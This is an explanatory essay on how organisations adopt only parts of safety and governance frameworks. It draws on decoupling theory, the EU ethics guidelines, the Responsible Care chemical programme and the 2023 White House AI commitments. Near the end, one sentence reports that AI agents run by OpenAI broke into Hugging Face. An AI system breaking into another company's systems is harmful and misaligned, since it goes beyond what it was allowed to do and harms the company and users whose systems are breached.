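# Selective adoption of AI safety and governance frameworks

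## What selective adoption means and how it can be recognised

In 2025 xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, signed only one of the three chapters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the chapter on safety and security. This is selective adoption, in which an organisation claims a framework but carries out only some of its parts. A framework here is any written set of principles, commitments or requirements that an organisation can adopt, whether a law, a technical standard, a public pledge or a company's own policy.

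By 2019 there were already more than 70 frameworks and lists of principles for AI ethics, according to Floridi's *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. An organisation that adopts one benefits immediately, because customers, investors and officials tend to assume it will follow the whole framework. The work of complying comes later, clause by clause, which gives the organisation a reason to keep the framework's name but drop some of its clauses. It can do this in five ways.

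- Choosing clauses: the organisation accepts some parts of the text and leaves the rest, as xAI did with the EU code.
- Narrowing scope: it accepts every clause but applies the clauses to less. A developer promises outside testing of its models, say, and then counts only the models on public sale.
- Adopting text without practice: it publishes the policy and carries on as before, like a company that announces an ethics board which never meets.
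- Redefining terms: it keeps the wording and changes what a word covers. A promise of "external review" is easy to keep if a paid consultant with a slide deck counts as a reviewer.
- Rewriting the promise later: it adopts the whole text and weakens it once a clause begins to bite, for instance by deleting a deadline the week before it falls.

Some forms of selective adoption are much easier to spot than others. Anyone can find missing clauses by comparing the adopted text with the original, and can find a rewritten promise by checking an archived copy. When an organisation adopts a text but doesn't follow it, the gap cannot be detected from the documents alone. Sociologists have studied this form longest.

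### Decoupling

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in their 1977 article "Institutionalized Organizations", argued that much of an organisation's formal structure (its offices, written rules and programmes) reflects what society expects of a proper organisation more than the needs of the work. Having the expected structure makes an organisation look legitimate, which brings funding and less scrutiny. When the structure would interfere with the work, organisations keep it formally but work differently in practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also keep inspection light, because close inspection would expose the gap. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because staff and outsiders assume good faith and don't check.

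Researchers had treated decoupling as a gap between policy and practice. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) thought this view had become too narrow. They added a gap between means and ends, where an organisation does what its policy requires but the activity has little to do with the policy's intended result. They argued that this means–ends gap is now more common and more consequential than the first, because growing demands for transparency push organisations to do what they have announced. Where the link between activity and goal is hard to see, efforts to monitor it make internal structures more complex, lead to endless reform, and often divert resources from the organisation's core goals.

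A means–ends gap is likely in AI safety. A developer may run every dangerous-capability test it promised, but there is still no agreed way to measure how much those tests lower the chance of a disaster. Selective adoption mostly concerns the gap between policy and practice, but an organisation can use the means–ends gap to defend it by arguing, sometimes correctly, that a clause it dropped never did any good.

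### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Decoupling is a neutral term, but the everyday words for the same kind of behaviour are accusations modelled on "greenwashing". The American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined that word in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and saved on laundry. Animal-welfare campaigners adapted it into "humanewashing" to describe meat and egg packaging that shows a rustic farm and hides industrial conditions.

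The term "ethics washing" brought the "-washing" suffix to technology policy. Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, an early source for the term, used it alongside "ethics-shopping". In *AI at the service of society*, slides for the European Parliament, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) defined it as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, similarly describes companies adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and escape rules that would demand real concessions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, instead applies the label wherever ethics becomes a reputational asset and stops being a binding constraint.

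Metzinger's and Green's definitions include a motive, so an accuser has to show what the company was trying to achieve. The 2026 definition refers only to function, which an observer can judge by checking whether the principles ever stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do.

"Ethics shopping" has two meanings. In 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, used it to mean moving AI work to regions with lower standards. Floridi's meaning is closer to selective adoption. He warned of a "supermarket of principles", where companies and governments pick whichever ethics best justifies what they already do. A company or government that does this may adopt its chosen framework in full, so a clause-by-clause comparison will not reveal that it was selective in choosing between frameworks.

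By 2023, people worried about catastrophic risk from AI were writing about safety-washing, by which they meant misleading the public into thinking that a product is safe or that a company gives safety high priority. Most of the tactics they described are inexpensive. A company can choose the approach to safety that suits it best and work only on that. It can use "safety" to mean that its chatbot avoids bias and insults. It can found a safety team, show the team to journalists and give it little power, or it can spread the idea that people who fear AI are cranks. Besides creating a false impression, safety-washing gives a company less reason to spend money on safety, because it already gets credit for being safe. The benchmark study *Safetywashing* (2024) later applied the word to gains in general capability that developers present as progress in safety.

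The comparison with greenwashing is limited because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers still disagree about what making AI safe involves. Someone who finds the arguments for human extinction weak, and who works on biased medical software because it could kill people, is doing safety work in the ordinary sense of the word. Calling that safety-washing treats a disagreement about priorities as dishonesty. The charge is better justified when a company knows which danger its audience has in mind, works on an easier one and lets the audience believe it is addressing the first.

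### The EU expert group's red lines

Green calls Metzinger's account of ethics washing in the EU's AI guidelines particularly striking. In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethics guidelines and separate policy recommendations. According to Metzinger's slides, 23 of the 52 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Four of the members were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry members, including those from lobby associations, in *No red lines*, an investigation based on interviews with members of the group.

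Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After holding workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and covert AI systems. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the guidelines of April 2019. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, attributed the deletion to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

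The softening started before the final round. The AI HLEG's public draft of December 2018, *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, already listed these uses under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". The members admitted that they had not agreed on how far each use was a concern, and they warned that the list might shrink. The draft was also inconsistent. In one passage they wrote that citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government", but in a later one they called mass scoring a danger to freedom and set conditions for scoring in limited domains. Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI "unimaginable", says EU think tank* lists scoring among the risks, with a demand for transparency, fairness and a way to challenge the score.

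Industry pressure doesn't explain every deletion. A section on long-term risks, such as AI that escapes human control or becomes conscious, was reduced to a footnote. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Floridi himself, had threatened to leave the group if the section stayed.

The fullest defence came from the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She pointed out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted binding ones should complain to the Commission. The group adopted its text by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and filed a dissent, but none did. On the most disputed points, including artificial general intelligence, members often did not split between industry and the rest. In its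 policy recommendations of June 2019, the group also called on the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns", and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and prior oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives.

Other members defended the result on different grounds. Floridi, who disclosed that Google Europe had funded some of his research, argued that ethics can shape legislation before it exists and that regulation may sometimes come too early. Hasselbalch, in *A human centric approach to AI*, called the negotiation a success and thought that autonomous weapons and mass scoring needed a regulatory framework with an unambiguous message, which a guideline could not give. Bonefeld-Dahl, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), praised a breakthrough by a very diverse group. Calls for red lines continued. In *Algorithmic accountability*, the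 digital rights organisation Access Now urged the Commission to set them itself, and Molavi (2019) replied to Smuha by arguing for effective red lines and for law enforcement as the next step.

Smuha's point about the mandate is sound, and the June recommendations are hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid legislation permanently. Her point about consensus is weaker. A rule that stops any one group from imposing its view also lets a determined group block a clause, and an outright ban is easier to block than a "concern". The lack of dissents is weak evidence of consensus, since Metzinger signed too. In an op-ed that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted in part, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on passages that were later dropped,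 endorsed both judgments. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes him as finding the abstract principles "at least acceptable" and the substance on concrete applications destroyed.

The guidelines did retain a general prohibition. Under them, certain rights cannot be balanced against other considerations, and where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the use of the system "should not proceed in that form". The developer decides when that is the case. A company could therefore adopt the guidelines in full and in good faith without coming across a specific use that they ruled out. Because the selection took place during drafting, it cannot be detected by later comparing the company's conduct with the text.

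The EU eventually banned social scoring in its 2024 AI Act, which also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places but does not cover military systems. The five years between the guidelines and the law are consistent with both Metzinger's view that the ethics debate delayed regulation to industry's benefit and Smuha's view that it helped prepare for regulation.

### Telling tailoring from cherry-picking

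Partial adoption is often sensible. A framework written for many kinds of organisation has to include clauses that some adopters cannot use. For example, a rule about guarding a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which amount to the model itself) has no point for a developer that publishes them. The EU group planned for such differences. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that users of the group's assessment list should adapt it to the application, since a system that recommends music raises fewer concerns than one that proposes medical treatment. Tailoring means leaving out or changing parts of a framework for a stated reason that the framework's purpose allows. If tailoring is forbidden, an organisation that must adopt clauses it has no use for will probably just produce paperwork for them, which is a form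 of decoupling.

In an older model from school regulation in the United States, schools can apply to state and federal governments for waivers from particular requirements. *Where's the "Up" in Bottom-Up Reform* (Honig, 2004) cites earlier research which found that waivers traditionally gave schools in an emergency some latitude, or more time to comply, but did not widen their authority to make decisions. Schools need outside approval for these exceptions, while a company can edit its own commitments without such approval unless the framework requires it.

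Four questions help to separate tailoring from cherry-picking.

| Question | Suggests tailoring | Suggests cherry-picking |
|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation disclose the omission? | It lists the missing parts next to its claim | Readers must compare the texts to find the gap |
| Does it give a reason? | The reason connects the clause's purpose with the organisation's own work | It gives none, or one that would excuse anybody |
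| Are the omitted parts the costly ones? | Cheap and expensive clauses are missing alike | The missing clauses would have cost money, delayed a release or let outsiders in |
| Can an outsider check? | An auditor, regulator or reader can test the reason and the remaining practice | Only the organisation holds the evidence |

None of these questions settles a case alone. A company can openly disclose that it has dropped every important clause. The question about cost needs the most care, because an expensive clause may also fit the organisation badly, and a small firm may skip a costly audit simply because of its size. One check is whether the stated reason would also apply to the clauses that the organisation kept. If "we are too small" would excuse the cheap clauses just as well, but the firm adopted all of those, then size was not the reason it skipped the expensive ones.

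The EU group's treatment of its red lines gets a mixed result. Its December draft disclosed the disagreement but not which members took which side. For a company that sells face recognition or scoring software, a flat ban would have been among the most costly parts of the text. Outsiders could not check the reasons, and they know about the bargaining only from members who chose to talk. Hasselbalch was content with the outcome but still called for an end to secrecy about how such groups select their members and negotiate their texts.

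### What outside evidence can show

Most people who assess whether a company has adopted a framework rely on what the company has published, which can lead them to overestimate or underestimate how much of it the company has adopted.

An organisation without a written policy on a practice may still follow it. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, argues that when outsiders can already see a practice, an organisation may avoid a formal policy on it to keep expectations low and stay free to change or stop the practice. He tested this on community policing in a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies. Agencies that used the practices more were more likely to have written policies, but the link was weaker where competing pressures called for flexibility. He found no support for the idea that powerful stakeholders could push agencies into writing policies as the practices became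 common. AI developers have much the same motive to leave tests out of their public policies, since critics can later accuse them of skipping any test they describe there.

A published policy also doesn't prove that a company follows it, as Meyer and Rowan argued. To find out what companies do in practice, researchers have had to study them from the inside. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* cites ethnographic and interview studies of "ethics owners", the employees in charge of ethics at technology companies. These employees turned responsibility into a matter of managing processes, which no one could have learned from reading the companies' principles.

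Ranking companies by their published safety documents measures only their disclosure, so a careful developer that publishes little will score below a careless one that publishes well-written documents. How much a gap in the record matters depends on what the framework requires. If a company never promised to publish its test results, their absence is weak evidence that it ran no tests. If it did promise, their absence is itself a breach, which an outsider can establish without knowing what happened inside the company.

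## Responsible Care: a chemical industry safety programme without sanctions

Responsible Care is a set of safety and environmental commitments that the American chemical industry drew up for itself in the late 1980s. Researchers can compare what its members promised with what they did, which is rare for a voluntary framework, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987. In 2000, the management scholars King and Lenox used those reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to test whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, and found no evidence that they did.

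### From Bhopal to the codes

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed. The damage to reputations spread well beyond Union Carbide. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Careless companies therefore damaged the reputations of careful ones, which could do little about it alone.

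The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association hoped to regain the public's trust and expected stricter regulation if it failed. Every company in the association had to take part. In a chapter on such codes, Nash observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

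Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They prescribed activities but did not specify results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper.

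Nobody outside the industry checked compliance. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so for failure to follow the codes. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law restricts how far competitors may punish one another, and the association's board consisted of executives from the companies it would have had to discipline.

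The nuclear power industry's equivalent body could get around this problem by passing its assessments to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The chemical association relied on embarrassment, holding meetings where executives from leading companies could press the laggards. It also held workshops where executives could share what worked. Supporters expected these meetings and workshops to change behaviour without formal penalties. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, called the programme far-reaching and sophisticated but identified collective action problems in it, because every company benefits from a better reputation for the industry, including those that do nothing to earn it.

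### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Economists describe two problems that can arise with a label that nobody polices. One is adverse selection, which concerns who joins. Outsiders can't easily tell a clean company from a dirty one, so they judge members partly by the label. Dirty companies gain more from this than clean ones, which gain little because their own records would have served them well enough. Regulators and campaigners may treat a dirty company as a typical member, and after an accident it can say that it followed accepted practice. If the association cannot keep dirty companies out, they join in disproportionate numbers. The label then becomes less informative, and clean companies may leave to avoid being associated with dirty ones, which makes the membership dirtier still.

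Moral hazard concerns what companies do after they join. Membership reduces the outside pressure on them to spend money on pollution control. The association can't see how much effort they make and doesn't punish them for making too little, so they can save money by filing the annual report and doing less of the work. This is decoupling with a financial motive, and it can leave a company polluting more than it would have outside the programme.

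The difference matters for judging the harm because moral hazard adds pollution. Under adverse selection alone, the label misleads the public but doesn't increase pollution, since the dirty companies were already dirty.

### Who joined and how fast they improved

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities.

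King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity. They divided the pounds released of each of 246 chemicals by the smallest accidental spill of that chemical that a company must report under federal rules. This threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively benign ones, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of the same size and line of business would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

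In 1990, companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier lines of business. Adverse selection predicts this pattern, but many of these members had not sought out the programme. They already belonged to the association when it made participation compulsory. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they too were dirtier than non-members, although the link was weaker. King and Lenox found no sign of the later stage, in which clean companies leave. The companies that left were also dirtier than those that had never joined.

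The evidence on improvement is less clear. In the simplest comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation between companies was 0.8. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox called the support for slower improvement weak, and were more confident that membership had not made companies improve faster.

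The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped mainly by turning public attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

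### Separating membership from the choice to join

Slower improvement among members doesn't prove that membership caused it. Companies whose pollution was hardest to remove may have joined to get help or to deflect criticism, and would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the two explanations in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study.

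They used the fact that a company joins as a whole while each of its plants pollutes separately. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do part of the work. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana, where the New Jersey pressure gives it no direct reason to change anything. If pollution in Louisiana changes when pressure in New Jersey leads Dow to join, membership is the likely cause. Economists call an outside influence like the New Jersey pressure an instrumental variable. For companies with a single plant, they used other instruments, including whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

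The method fails if plants share technology, because equipment developed for a plant in New Jersey might then also reduce pollution at one in Louisiana. The statistical tests did not reject the validity of the instruments, but no test can prove an instrument valid.

In the early version, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, member plants emitted roughly 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than non-members before the correction. After the correction, the gap was only 3–5% and not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In the version published in 2013, which had a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

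The change between versions is a reason not to treat 15.9% as precise, but neither version showed an average reduction. Adverse selection has stronger support overall, because both research teams found that members were dirtier and, in the early version, correcting for the choice to join removed most of the gap. The evidence for moral hazard comes mainly from the 2013 estimate.

### Fewer accidents

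The same two economists found a much better result on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, pairing member plants with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66.

The larger figure calls for caution. In their slides on *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran mark it as significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Their model also implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants. The actual rate at non-member plants was 1.12, so the estimate assumes that member plants were inherently almost four times as dangerous as non-members.

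Still, accidents could plausibly have fallen while pollution didn't. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safety improves when senior managers focus on it, which a report signed by the chief executive encourages them to do. Workers want safe plants, and fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs. Cutting toxic releases usually takes capital investment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies got little in return. If both findings hold, members carried out the safety part of the framework, which paid for itself, but neglected pollution reduction, even though all of them had formally accepted the whole framework.

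### What outside certification changed

The association moved slowly towards outside checks. In 1996 it added a voluntary peer review of members' management systems, which did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law. In 2002 it announced a redesign. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), laws and regulations by then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer set a company apart. Compulsory certification began in 2005. Independent auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and facilities. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years.

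Auditors certify that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them, but they do not require any particular level of emissions. A company with high emissions can therefore pass if its procedures are in order. This was also the main weakness of the original codes.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared how emissions changed after 2005 at member and non-member plants. Using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, it found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years, and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened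 or how severe they were.

This evidence is thin. Khanna and Vidovic worked on both studies, which cover only one programme in one country, up to 2010. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Members also knew from 2002 that audits were coming, and any early preparation would have made the change after 2005 look smaller.

Research on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management on which the association modelled its certification, is more encouraging but mixed. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues describes two systematic studies, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Toffel, in which certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones, and work by King and others in which certification was not associated with lower emissions. So outside audits may help in some programmes, but there is no good evidence that they did in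 Responsible Care.

King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need impartial evaluation and an outside power to discipline members, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation. Certification gave Responsible Care a form of such evaluation but added no new penalty for polluting.

### The industry's own figures

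When Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002, the association replied that it had already replaced the programme he described. Its representative, Yosie, pointed to the new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). This was a fair objection to applying the old results to the new programme, but the later studies of certification weaken it because they tested the redesigned version and found no measurable gain.

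The American Chemistry Council now publishes performance figures measured against 2017. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants and nearly 1,200 facilities under third-party audit. The 2024 edition had reported a 2% rise in the same pollutants since 2017, which the council attributed to a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting. That explanation is reasonable, but the 2025 edition omits the number of facilities reporting, so readers can't tell whether plants became cleaner or fewer of them reported.

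Neither sheet compares members with non-members. King and Lenox found that emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in a decade when members improved no faster than non-members, so a fall among members could just reflect new laws and better equipment.

The safety figures are stronger. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) records 24% fewer of the most serious class of process safety events since 2017 and 26% fewer injuries and illnesses per employee. The Council also says that its members are three times safer than the chemical business overall. This at least compares companies within the industry, and it fits the earlier finding on accidents. But it doesn't adjust for plant size or type, which can reverse the result. Between 1988 and 2001, member plants had more accidents than others (1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12), even though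 Finger and Gamper-Rabindran concluded that the programme was preventing accidents.

The studies end in 2010 and the association's figures start in 2017, so neither can directly refute the other. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Measuring Our Progress to Enhance Our Performance*, in 2024 members began giving the association the air emissions data they already report to the EPA. Non-members also report to the EPA, so the association could now publish the missing comparison between members and non-members.

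## The 2023 White House commitments and the 2026 accord

In 2023, the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Chemical plants in the United States must report their toxic releases whether or not they belong to Responsible Care, but AI developers had no comparable duty. To check whether the companies kept their commitments, outsiders had to rely mainly on what the companies chose to publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed this material for all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found public evidence for, on average, 53% of the promises they checked.

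Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. There was no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no way of monitoring them. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

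The table lists the commitments with the average score that Wang and colleagues gave for each.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to make models cause harm, in order to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
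| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Provenance and watermarking | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety results | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Empower trust and safety teams, and advance safety research, privacy and child protection | 55% |
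| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 35% |

### Which models the promises covered

The July 2023 text applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It therefore left out every model already on the market, and any new model that was not more powerful than the best existing one. A company a year behind the leaders could keep releasing new models without any of them being covered. The word "current" could mean July 2023, in which case most later flagship models would be covered because developers soon overtook GPT-4, or it could mean the date of each release, in which case only models more powerful than all earlier ones would be.

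In September the White House changed the comparison, so that a model counted if it was more powerful overall than the best model the company itself had produced. This suited the new signatories, since Adobe or Cohere might never have had a model in scope under the July wording. But the new text still left out models companies were already selling, and later ones that were smaller or cheaper than the flagship. Because the test was overall power, it also left out specialised models that were weaker in general but more dangerous in a field such as biology.

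The September wording also left a gap that the July wording did not. If a company keeps its best model in-house and releases a weaker one that is still more capable than anything on the market, only the July wording covers the released model, because it sets the threshold at the industry frontier rather than at the company's own best model.

The watermarking promise also covered only systems that a company introduced after developing its watermarking system, so the company could control when the duty began. As with the EU's ethics guidelines, much of the narrowing in scope happened during drafting, and a company could keep these promises in full even if they didn't cover many of its models.

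### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the commitments word for word. That made 480 company-indicator pairs. For each pair, they looked for documents the company had published by 31 December 2024 and gave a point if these showed that the company had done what the excerpt described. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest.

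Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship. This was practical, but it did not apply the scope clause, so a company could object that its flagship was never covered.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

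The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's business. Their study has no scores from before 2023 or for companies that never signed, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour.

### The arithmetic of the security score

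Three indicators concern the security of model weights: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. In the paper's abstract, the average for the 16 companies is 17%, with 11 at zero. That average is equivalent to about eight of the 48 cells (three indicators for each company).

The detailed table lists 11 points in total, an average of 23%, and only ten companies at zero. The difference is due to Palantir, which received all three points by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. The abstract counts Palantir among the companies at zero, while the results section combines the 23% average with the older count of 11 companies at zero.

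Only the other eight points rest on evidence. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each, and Amazon and Google one each. Without Palantir, the total is eight points out of 45, or 18%, and ten of the 15 companies score zero. Security is therefore the weakest area however Palantir is counted. The overall average rounds to 53% with or without Palantir's three points (256 or 253 points out of 480).

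Default points matter much more for watermarking, because half of the companies had no models that produced sound or images and received full marks automatically. The eight companies with such models still averaged about 84%, the best result for any commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets the industry standard for labelling such content, so they had their own reasons to work on watermarking.

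Wang and colleagues did not apply defaults evenly. Palantir got full marks for protecting model weights and zero for red-teaming, although both commitments assume that a company has its own model. The researchers acknowledge that some commitments made little sense for some signatories. A low total for such a company may reflect this poor fit more than a failure to keep its commitments.

### Which low scores suggest cherry-picking

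A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence. It doesn't show that the company did nothing. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it did not show that they covered the kinds of risk in the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything.

Companies may have good reason to say little about weight security, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators in public. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider risk programme, and this disclosure seems unlikely to help anyone evade the programme. Some of the zero scores are also less troubling than they look. Meta had less to guard because it released the weights of its main models, although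 the commitment did cover weights before their release. The security scores are a reason to question the companies, but they are poor evidence of selective adoption.

The scores for public reporting are better evidence, because here the companies had promised to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Far fewer got credit for reporting safety information that could embarrass them. Five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations, and five (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) got the point for reporting the results of adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model.

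Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. The text let companies withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The scoring could also be strict. Nvidia published safety results but lost the point because none covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. But a company that published no results at all broke a promise, either to run the tests or to report them, unless the results were too dangerous to publish or its models fell outside the scope clause.

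The companies also scored poorly on third-party reporting. Eight scored zero, including Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce, which all had their own models. A reward for finding flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to advertise it, and secrecy can't explain the missing evidence. Keeping this promise costs money and invites outsiders to look for faults.

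Two companies claimed credit by using a term too broadly. Salesforce cited its reward programme as proof that it had met the commitment on third-party reporting, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publicly released documents as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues required more than public disclosure for that commitment.

The companies promised to red-team their models for a list of risks, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for the full list. Amazon described tests for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but the researchers found no evidence that it had tested whether models could copy themselves or what effects giving a model tools would have.

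The journalist Melissa Heikkilä found a similar pattern in 2024, when she asked the seven original signatories for their own accounts of their progress and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. The last three all require companies to give outsiders information or involve them.

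### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two months earlier, AI agents run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had also signed in 2023 but were not among the six.

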